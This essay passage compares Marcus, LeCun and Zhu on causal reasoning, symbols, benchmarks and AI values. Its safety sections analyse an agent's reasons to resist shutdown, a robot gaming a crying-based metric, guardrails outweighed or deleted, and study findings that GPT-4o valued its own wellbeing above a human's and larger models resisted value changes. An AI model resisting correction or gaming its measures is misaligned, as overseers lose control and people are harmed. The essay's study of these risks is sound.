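With Ernest Davis and Noah Frazier-Logue, Marcus wrote general axioms about containers, such as that two objects can't overlap in space and that a closed container completely surrounds a cavity. From such axioms, a machine should be able to infer that water in a kettle with its lid on can only come out of the spout, even in an odd Victorian kettle whose spout is hidden under the handle.

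Writing such axioms by hand is slow. CYC, a project that had been writing them for common sense since 1984, had taken thousands of person-years, and Marcus himself calls the results uncompelling. He knew of no system that could learn them. His compromise is to build in basic frameworks for time, space and causality and let the machine learn nearly everything else.

Current models can explain what happens when a bottle breaks, so the GPT-2 examples are now weak evidence against them. But networks still lack a guarantee that explicit rules can provide. A programmer can show that a copying rule works for every number, while a network that has copied a million numbers correctly might still fail on the next.

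### State, action, next state

LeCun proposes no special machinery for causes. In LeCun and Manyika, he treats his kind of world model as already causal because it predicts how an action will change the current state ("state, action, next state"), unlike a model that only predicts how the world will carry on by itself. The system learns to do this by gradient descent, the usual method of reducing a network's prediction error in small steps. He compares this learning to eight-month-olds throwing toys off a high chair, one after another, and watching them fall.

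The hospital shows when this works. If the system's description of a patient includes how severe the illness is, its predictions about the drug will be right. If severity is missing, it will learn that the drug does harm, even though its predictor takes the action as an input. In general,

*P*(next state | state, action) = *P*(next state | state, *do*(action))

holds only if nothing outside the recorded state influenced both the choice of action and the result. An infant or a robot that tries things at random meets this condition. A system that learns from recordings of someone else's choices may not, and LeCun lists the treatment of patients among the uses he has in mind.

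### How much to build in

LeCun and Marcus argued about symbols directly in 2022. In *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, Browning and LeCun agreed that humanlike AI must be able to manipulate symbols, as people do in algebra, but held that a network can learn to do so from examples. They thought humans had learned it too, and described words, maps and numerals as inventions that helped people cooperate. They argued that most common sense works without these symbols, by simulating what might happen and choosing the best outcome, so a hand-built symbolic module would force all reasoning through an unnecessary bottleneck. They added that critics had wrongly declared neural networks stuck several times since the 1960s.

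Marcus, in *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, replied that they had confused how a system arises with how it works. In his view, a network that learns to manipulate symbols is still a hybrid of networks and symbols. He had never denied that a network could learn this, but he thought it unlikely, partly because infants seem to generalise abstract patterns long before anyone teaches them algebra. He added that deep learning's past successes don't guarantee it will overcome the next obstacle.

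Marcus's most effective argument is that LeCun builds in a good deal himself. LeCun's convolutional network learns faster because of a built-in assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in an image. In a later open letter, Marcus recalled that LeCun had argued against innate structure in their 2017 debate, yet JEPA has separate modules for perception, memory and action before it learns anything.

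That shows some inconsistency over the years, but LeCun's built-in parts are different in kind from the concepts Marcus wants to give the machine. A memory module contains no facts, and convolution has nothing to do with objects or causes. Marcus described the remaining difference fairly when he said that he would use as much existing knowledge as possible, while LeCun would rather have his systems reinvent it.

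Zhu's position is closer to Marcus's on structure than to LeCun's on learning from the physical world. Zhu and colleagues want an explicit model of physics, and they object to networks that go straight from image to action and leave their understanding implicit in the weights. But Marcus's container axioms are statements in logic, while Zhu's structures are usually graphs with probabilities attached, which the system revises as it learns.

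Zhu and LeCun both start from vision, whereas Marcus also wants machines to draw on written knowledge such as Wikipedia. This brings him closer than the other two to the companies building LLMs. But LeCun and Zhu differ over how much data a learner should need, and Zhu wants the learner to choose its own experiments.

### The blicket machine

The psychologists Alison Gopnik and David Sobel devised a way to study how children do this, using a machine that lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are placed on it. Marcus and Zhu's group both cite the work as an example of what machines should be able to do.

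Suppose the machine lights if at least one blicket is on it. There are three objects, *A*, *B* and *C*, each of which may or may not be a blicket, so there are 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 possibilities. Someone puts *A* and *B* on the machine and it lights. That rules out the two cases in which neither *A* nor *B* is a blicket and leaves six: *A* only, *B* only, *A* and *B*, *A* and *C*, *B* and *C*, or all three. The middle column of the table shows how the next trial would divide these six.

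| Next trial | One blicket is enough: lights / stays dark | Two may be needed: lights / stays dark |
|---|---|---|
| *A* alone | 4 / 2 | 4 / 4 |
| *C* alone | 3 / 3 | 3 / 5 |
| *A* and *C* | 5 / 1 | 6 / 2 |

If the six are equally likely, testing *C* alone is the most informative, because it eliminates half of them whatever happens. (For someone who means to identify every blicket, starting with *A* is just as good. Either way it takes 2⅔ further trials on average, which is the minimum.)

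A system of Marcus's kind would hold a rule with a variable: for any *x*, if *x* is a blicket and *x* is on the machine, the machine lights. It would list the six cases, count how each trial divides them, and choose *C*. Zhu's agent would do something similar, with the light as a fluent and placing an object as the action, but its choice would also depend on its goals. A curious agent would test *C*, while one that wanted to turn the light on with a single object would try *A*, which works in four of the six cases.

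LeCun's system would predict the light from what it had learned on many earlier machines, not from a list. He hopes it would also predict how reliable each prediction is. He told Manyika that a system should try actions whose outcomes it is unsure of. *A* has a 67% chance of lighting the machine and *C* has 50%, so his system too would choose *C*, whose outcome is less certain. But a network that had not been trained on such machines would have no basis for those percentages, and if a faulty machine lit at random, the system could keep testing it forever. V-JEPA 2 does not seek out uncertain outcomes, since it only plans towards a goal that someone gives it.

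If the machine might need two blickets, there are two more possibilities, both with *A* and *B* as blickets, and the right-hand column shows that *A* alone becomes the better test. So the best experiment depends on which rules the learner considers. A learner with "one is enough" built in would learn quickly in most situations but make serious mistakes in the others. According to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), adults also lean towards the one-is-enough rule, while young children explore without that bias.

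### What the tests found

Ma and colleagues describe EST, a computer version of the blicket task that Zhu's group built in 2022. An agent chooses which objects to put on the machine but doesn't have to control an arm. The learning methods of the time, including some based entirely on LLMs, did worse than a simple, inefficient search. Ma and colleagues concluded that LLMs did no better than chance because they had learned so little about blickets from the internet.

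LLM agents have since improved. *Separable Pathways* reports that they now reliably work out rules where one object is enough but, as adults tend to, fail when two objects are needed together. Some of the improvement may come from practice. *REASONING GYM* (2025), a collection of training problems for LLMs, can generate blicket puzzles automatically, though the model gets a fixed list of results and can't choose its own trials. To make prior knowledge less useful, *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) renamed the objects "nexioms". The task is otherwise the same, so a model that had practised on blickets could still have an advantage.

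Another test from Zhu's laboratory, OpenLock, was a series of virtual escape rooms. A player used a robot arm to push and pull levers and had to find every combination that opened the door. In some rooms one lever controlled access to several others, and in the rest several levers led to the same one. The levers then changed position but still depended on each other in the same way, and the last room had four levers instead of three.

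People came close to the best possible performance, and practice in the earlier rooms helped them in the last one. They were compared with reinforcement learning programs, which learn from rewards by trial and error. Most of these programs did worse after practice than without it, but one, called A2C, improved in one condition. Even after training only on four-lever rooms, the best two programs needed about 10 attempts in one type of room and 25 in the other.

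The comparison was uneven, because the people had a lifetime of experience opening doors and the programs had none. Still, it shows that the reinforcement learning of 2020 failed to learn a structure that people found easily. The nearest recent counterpart is the simulated humanoid tests of 2026, in which the best LLMs often did apply what they had practised in new rooms.

Corr2Cause, by Jin and others, removes the physical setting. It tests whether models can tell if a causal claim follows from a list of which variables correlate. For example, if *A* and *B* each correlate with *C* but not with each other, and there are no hidden variables, then *C* can't be the cause of both, since that would make *A* and *B* correlate too. The F1 score combines the share of a model's yes answers that are correct with the share of true claims it finds. GPT-4 scored 29.08, against 20.38 for random guessing.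 BART, an older and much smaller model, scored 33.38. Some models did well after training on the task, but no longer did when the researchers changed the variable names or the wording.

Tang and others, including Song-Chun Zhu, replaced the words in reasoning problems with arbitrary symbols, so that "The bear likes the dog" became "The e4 likes the e5". When GPT-4 had to infer a rule from examples, its accuracy fell from 53.9% with ordinary words to 8.93% with symbols. Random guessing scored 3.57%, and a program based on logic scored 57.1%.

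Ma and colleagues' claim that performance fell almost to chance is true only of inferring rules. When GPT-4 had to apply rules it was given, its accuracy fell from 86.2% to 71.1%, while guessing would have scored about 50%. It relied heavily on the meanings of words when inferring rules, and much less when applying them.

These scores are from 2023 and are probably out of date. LLMs now write formal proofs that would fail the check if a single symbol were misplaced. But writing a proof means applying known rules, which GPT-4 was already relatively good at. Later agents had trouble with two-blicket machines, which suggests that LLMs have improved less at finding unfamiliar rules by experiment.

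### Who does the searching

Marcus favours combining neural networks with symbolic methods, an approach usually called neurosymbolic AI, and he applies the term broadly. In 2020 his examples included Google Search and AlphaGo, in which networks judged positions in the game of Go while a conventional program searched through possible moves. He later added AlphaGeometry and, in the interview with Hoffmann *‘Not on the Best Path’*, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. By the definition he gave in 2022, any system that uses both networks and symbols is a hybrid. That includes an LLM that writes a proof and sends it to a proof-checker, or one that writes a program and runs it. By that definition, the mathematical results of 2026 are successes for neurosymbolic AI.

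A proof-checker follows exact rules that are built in, not learned approximations, and it provides the reliability that Marcus said networks lacked. It is the kind of bottleneck that Browning and LeCun feared a symbolic module would be, but in mathematics that is an advantage because it rejects invalid steps.

But a proof-checker mostly just accepts or rejects what it is given. The LLM still has to choose a strategy, think of the intermediate results and write them in a formal language that it learned from examples. Browning and LeCun predicted something close to this, a network that learns to use symbols without having them built in. In AlphaGo the conventional program organised the search, whereas here the LLM does most of the searching. Mathematicians use proof-checkers too, and nobody regards the software as part of their brains.

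The results don't fully support LeCun's view either. He thinks machines should search in an abstract representation, and he calls the LLM method of generating many candidates and picking the best "very primitive". He also pointed out that a system can grade its own proofs and programs during training. Training with a checker may therefore have given a model skills that it keeps without the checker, so it is hard to separate the model's contribution from the checker's.

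A better test is to add or remove the symbolic part and see what changes. *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents* (2026) did this with a seven-billion-parameter LLM, small by current standards, whose weights stayed fixed. The model proposed causes, and a separate rule accepted each one only if a controlled pair of trials supported it and unrelated actions didn't. Prompting the model to think about causes wasn't enough to clean up its results, but the rule improved them. This favours Marcus and Zhu, at least for a model of that size.

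None of this supports Marcus's larger proposal that machines need built-in concepts of time, space and causality. A proof-checker also can't discover causes. It could confirm the arithmetic in the hospital example, but not that severity was the only thing the doctors had considered. To find that out, the doctors would have to give the drug to patients at random.

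## Values, goals and safety

A machine that understands cause and effect can work out how to achieve a goal, but it still needs a source of goals. In Song-Chun Zhu's design, goals come from the agent's values, which lead it to find its own tasks. Tong Tong, for example, wiped up spilt milk because she preferred things tidy. The values are also meant to make the agent trustworthy, since people who know them can predict what it will do when it has no instructions. LeCun would let people set the machine's task and build limits around it. Marcus wants machines to have explicit values, and he also wants regulators to oversee them.

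### C, U and V

*A Mathematical Formulation of AGI in the (C, U, V) Framework* (He, Fang and colleagues, 2026), with Zhu as last author, gives the most formal account of his design. *U* is the agent's set of skills, {*u*<sub>1</sub>, …, *u*<sub>*N*</sub>}. Each skill takes in a scene, *x*, and produces something useful, such as the names of the objects in it. *V* is the agent's set of values, with a separate dimension for each, such as health, wealth or peace. *C* is the cognitive architecture that connects the skills and values.

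*C* starts with a value selector, which picks the values that matter at the moment:

*V*<sub>select</sub>(*V*; *θ*<sub>agent</sub>).

Here *θ*<sub>agent</sub> is the agent's profile, including its temperament and cultural background. A skill selector then picks the skills that could serve those values in scene *x*. The agent uses these skills to build a parse graph, a diagram of the people and things in the scene and how they relate. It also builds a graph of a future scene in which the selected values would be better satisfied. The agent's task is the path from the present graph to the future one, and any standard learning method can supply the actions.

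Zhu and his colleagues sort values into three levels. *V*<sub>0</sub> covers the agent's own needs, such as food and comfort. *V*<sub>+</sub> covers its dealings with other individuals, including reputation and responsibility, and *V*<sub>++</sub> covers society. An agent moves up as it meets its lower needs, and its values change as it gains experience and imitates others.

The mathematics is thinnest where safety needs it most. He and colleagues leave the link between a scene and the value it provides as an "unknown underlying function". They do prove some results about convergence, treating the agent as a point that moves through the space of possible *C*, *U* and *V*. If it moves according to

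d(*C*, *U*, *V*)/d*t* = −∇*F*(*C*, *U*, *V*),

then the quantity *F* never increases, and under further conditions the agent settles down. But *F* could be almost anything, so a proof that an agent's values will stop changing doesn't show that they'll stop somewhere good. The equations also have no term for a guardrail or a shutdown command.

### The Tong Test

*The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to grade such agents in a simulated world. A task is a pair (*ϕ*<sub>initial</sub>, *ϕ*<sub>target</sub>) of starting states and target states, such as an empty cup and a full one. The software can generate endless new pairs, which makes it hard to train for the test by memorising tasks.

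The test has five dimensions of ability: vision, language, reasoning, motor skills and learning. Its sixth dimension is values, which have five levels, rising from survival needs through emotional and social values to the values of a group. Peng and colleagues based the levels on psychological theories such as Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs.

Examiners test an agent's values by putting it in a scene without giving it a goal. If the agent moves a cup that is about to fall off a table, they take this as a sign that it values safety. It might value tidiness instead, so they would need several scenes to tell the difference.

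The scoring is a bigger problem. An agent's level is the highest one at which it can complete a task, so an agent that is usually careless could score highly on values by acting very responsibly once. Scoring the best performance makes sense for motor skills, but with values the worst behaviour matters more.

Peng and colleagues don't rely on values alone for safety. They call it "essential" to build separate systems that constrain the tasks an agent sets itself and how it carries them out. They don't explain how those systems would work.

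### Three scouts and a commander

Zhu's group has tested whether robots can learn a person's values quickly. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) describes a computer game in which students commanded three robot scouts. The scouts had to cross an unknown map of 20 by 20 tiles, and could save time, investigate suspicious devices, explore or collect gold. Each student received weights for these four goals, adding up to 100%. The scouts didn't know the weights and started by assuming 25% for each.

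In each round every scout proposed a route, and the student accepted or rejected it. The scouts modelled the chance of acceptance as

*P*(accept) = *e*<sup>*βθ·f*<sub>1</sub></sup> / (*e*<sup>*βθ·f*<sub>1</sub></sup> + *e*<sup>*βθ·f*<sub>0</sub></sup>),

where *θ* is the list of weights, *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>0</sub> are the expected results for the four goals with and without the proposal, and *β* reflects how reliably people choose the better option. If a student rejected a long detour to inspect a device, the scouts would give more weight to time and less to devices. They also assumed that the student was trying to teach them, so they compared the answers they got with the answers the student could have given.

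Yuan and colleagues analysed 135 students in three groups of 45. One group saw only the proposals, another also got a one-sentence reason for each, and the third got a full explanation of benefits and drawbacks. The scouts learned in the same way in every group. The rank correlation between their estimates and the true weights was about 0.2 with proposals only, 0.4 with brief reasons and 0.5 with full explanations. If no goals are tied, these correlations mean the scouts put roughly 60%, 70% and 75% of pairs of goals in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing.

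The scouts learned something from about 16 rounds of yes-or-no answers, and explaining themselves helped. The difference between brief and full explanations wasn't significant, though full ones gave students a better idea of the scouts' reasoning. But getting 75% of pairs right is still far from knowing what someone wants. The programmers had also chosen the four goals, so the scouts could not have discovered that a commander cared about a fifth, such as not losing any scouts.

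The experiment does not support Zhu's idea that shared values earn trust. Students trusted the scouts about equally in all three groups, even though the scouts understood some of them much better than others. This may be because the scouts always reached their destination, as Yuan and colleagues suggest.

### LeCun's costs and guardrails

LeCun's agent has costs in place of the values in Zhu's agent. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes a module that measures the agent's discomfort as a single number. One part of the module, the intrinsic cost, is fixed and measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the agent or a broken rule. The other part, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic costs. For example, it might learn that a robot should slow down before it reaches the stairs.

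In his Harvard slides, LeCun adds guardrails, which are permanent cost terms meant to keep people safe. The agent still plans by searching for the best sequence of actions, but it now minimises

*C*<sub>task</sub>(*s*<sub>*T*</sub>) + *G*(*s*<sub>1</sub>) + … + *G*(*s*<sub>*T*</sub>),

where *s*<sub>*t*</sub> is the predicted state after *t* actions, *C*<sub>task</sub> is the distance from the goal and *G* is the guardrail cost. Since *G* applies at every step, a good outcome doesn't hide a dangerous moment on the way there. When the agent splits a large plan, such as a trip to Paris, into smaller ones, such as finding a taxi, the guardrails apply to those too. LeCun calls this being safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". His complaint about LLMs is that they only imitate the behaviour in their training data.

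### A child asks for scissors

Peng and colleagues ask what a household robot should do when a small child wants sharp scissors to play with.

In Zhu's design, the child's request is only one fact about the scene. The value selector might pick the child's safety and the child's enjoyment. The robot would then imagine future scenes that serve both, such as the child cutting paper with blunt scissors or making something with a parent. It would choose one of these as its task, so the robot would set the goal rather than the child. The value it places on safety stops it from handing over the sharp scissors. If that fails, the remaining safeguard is the separate system that Peng and colleagues call for but don't describe.

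In LeCun's design, the child sets the goal unless the robot's owners have restricted who may give it orders. The task cost is low if the child ends up with scissors. The robot's world model predicts that the child will be holding a sharp blade, so the guardrail adds a penalty. Suppose that failing the task adds 10 points to the total cost and the penalty adds 6. Handing over the scissors then has a lower total cost than refusing, so the robot hands them over, but it would refuse if the penalty were 20.

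So a guardrail that is just another cost can be outweighed. LeCun could make it absolute by giving it an infinite cost, but then the robot would have to reject any plan with any chance of injury, which might be nearly every plan in a home with a small child. In practice, someone would have to decide how much risk is acceptable. His slides mention planning for the worst case or for the average case, and that choice matters a great deal here.

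If nobody had written a guardrail about blades, LeCun's robot would obey. Zhu's might still refuse if it had learned to care about the child's safety in general, but the same concern could lead it to lock away a dressmaker's scissors without being asked. LeCun's robot is less likely to do that, though its intrinsic costs also act as drives, so it might recharge itself without being told.

### Explicit values and outside checks

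Marcus would write safety rules explicitly. In *Rebooting AI* (2019), he and Ernest Davis argued that a robot can't follow an instruction to avoid harming people unless it can represent what harm is. A system of the kind he favours could hold a rule that for any *x* and *y*, if *x* is sharp and *y* is a small child, the robot must not give *x* to *y* without an adult's permission. The rule would still need exceptions, and "harm" is much harder to define than "sharp", but a mistake in the rule would be easier to find than one in a learned value or cost.

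Marcus thinks people other than developers should inspect AI systems too. In his May 2023 testimony to the US Senate, he proposed a safety review before companies release AI systems widely, like the review of new drugs, and an agency that could recall systems afterwards. He has also called for an international agency. These proposals don't depend on his technical views, because regulators could inspect an LLM, Zhu's agent or LeCun's, though some would be much harder to understand.

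### When the values are wrong

If a robot's designers want it to comfort children and measure success by how little a child cries, the robot could succeed by giving the child sweets all day or distracting her with a screen until she fell asleep. The problem is much the same whether the designers call less crying a value, as Zhu would, or more crying a cost, as LeCun would. A capable planner searches through many possible actions, so it is good at finding ones that satisfy the measure but defeat its purpose.

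People have a better chance of correcting Zhu's agent because it can revise its values in response to them, but this also gives it more ways to go wrong. Zhu and his colleagues suggest that the value selector should give more weight to values that have brought higher rewards. Such an agent could drift towards values that are easy to satisfy.

LeCun's fixed costs can't drift in that way, but any mistake in them remains until someone rebuilds the system. If the guardrail works on the agent's learned representation of the world, further learning could also change what it responds to. A rule about "a child near a blade" would fail if the agent began to represent children or blades differently, even though nobody had changed the rule.

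An agent with almost any lasting goal has some reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve much afterwards. Zhu's agent is more likely to have this reason because it always has goals of its own. If it values a child's safety and the child is near a busy road, letting someone switch it off looks like a bad choice. LeCun's agent can be given a task that ends, but its intrinsic cost includes damage to itself, so it too has a built-in reason to protect itself. Neither design specifies how to make an agent accept correction that conflicts with its goals.

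### Whether LLMs have values

Zhu's group says that LLMs lack a value system that could drive them to set their own tasks. Zhu and colleagues add that chatbots learn from many people with conflicting values, so they may give conflicting answers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that LLMs' preferences were more consistent than this suggests.

They gave 23 LLMs pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which they preferred. They then looked for cycles, in which a model prefers *A* to *B*, *B* to *C* and *C* to *A*. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples. In the largest models the figure was below 1%. They could also fit the answers with a utility function, which gives each outcome a score with some random variation, so that

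*P*(*x* preferred to *y*) = Φ((*μ*<sub>*x*</sub> − *μ*<sub>*y*</sub>) / √(*σ*<sub>*x*</sub><sup>2</sup> + *σ*<sub>*y*</sub><sup>2</sup>)).

Here *μ* is an outcome's average score, *σ* is how much the score varies, and Φ turns the result into a probability. The fit improved as models grew.

Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's. Larger models were also less willing to have their values changed, though Mazeika and colleagues point out that this doesn't show models actively resisting change. The findings are still a warning for anyone who, like Zhu, wants to give machines firmer values.

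Later work suggests that the preferences are less coherent than they seemed. Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took 100 of the outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. They compared every version with 30 other outcomes. A model that prefers *A* to *B* should also prefer an improved *A* to *B*, so its preference for an outcome should never weaken as the outcome improves. The table shows how often the GPT-5.4 models passed this test.

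| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict, because one small dip among the seven versions counts as a failure. But the largest model did worse than the middle one, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that values become coherent with scale. Letting a model reason before answering helped more than making it bigger. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) adds that a model's measured preferences change with the setting in which people use it. According to *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), earlier work also found large differences between models' stated preferences and those revealed by their choices.

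LLMs have preferences that are far from random but not very dependable, so it's too strong to say that they have no values. Zhu could reply that he means something else by values, because a model that answers questions about parrots isn't setting itself a task. That is fair, but his group also wants AI to have values so that it can use good judgement, and LLMs show better judgement than his argument suggests. For example, a current chatbot would probably tell the child to ask a parent about the scissors.

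### Catastrophic risk

LeCun is the least worried of the three, with "zero concerns" about human extinction. Yet Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he thought human-level AI could arrive within five to ten years, and that he compared making it safe to making aircraft safe through careful engineering and regulation. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because engineers learned a lot from crashes that each killed a limited number of people, and an aircraft doesn't search for plans that get around its safety systems.

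Marcus has long considered extinction unlikely, but he takes lesser catastrophes seriously. He signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. His main worry then was what careless companies and malicious users could do with unreliable AI, which can be dangerous without general intelligence. In 2025 he wrote that his estimate of the risk of doom had risen, though from a low base.

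It is unclear how dangerous Zhu thinks a real AGI would be. He dismissed talk of extinction as largely marketing, but he was talking about the companies that sell LLMs. His group's paper calls for separate systems to constrain such an agent, which suggests that he sees some danger, and a paper by He and colleagues lists safety among the central requirements of good research. Neither paper estimates the risk.

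### Whose values

Peng and colleagues, including Zhu, want AGI to follow the values of human society, "rather than the values of specific individuals or organizations". Zhu and colleagues propose "predefining clear values and principles", and they criticise chatbots for straying from mainstream social norms. But someone has to choose those values and principles, and societies disagree about which norms are mainstream.

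Researchers at CSET think that in China such a system would reinforce state ideology. The wording gives this some support. Zhu and his colleagues list democracy, civilization and the rule of law as examples of society's values, and all three are among the twelve "core socialist values" that the Chinese Communist Party promotes. This is weak evidence about Zhu's intentions, since a scientist in Beijing might use the official vocabulary out of habit or caution. The framework would also work with any other list of values, and the agent's profile allows for different cultures. The stronger reason for concern is that a government that could choose the values would have a machine that acts on them without being asked.

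LeCun's answer is to have many systems. He expects AI assistants to mediate nearly everything people do online, which would give a few companies great influence over what people read and believe. He therefore wants open models that different countries and groups can adapt. This conflicts with his guardrails because, even if the agent cannot change them, anyone who can download and modify the whole system can delete *G* from the equation.

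Marcus wants the public to decide, through governments. In *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024), he argued that companies won't restrain themselves and that citizens should push for regulation. That works best where citizens can replace their government, and elsewhere regulation could produce the outcome that worries CSET.

Mazeika and colleagues instead trained a model to match the preferences of an assembly of citizens simulated from US census data, and found that its political bias fell. Real citizens might have had different preferences, and an assembly based on another country's census almost certainly would have.
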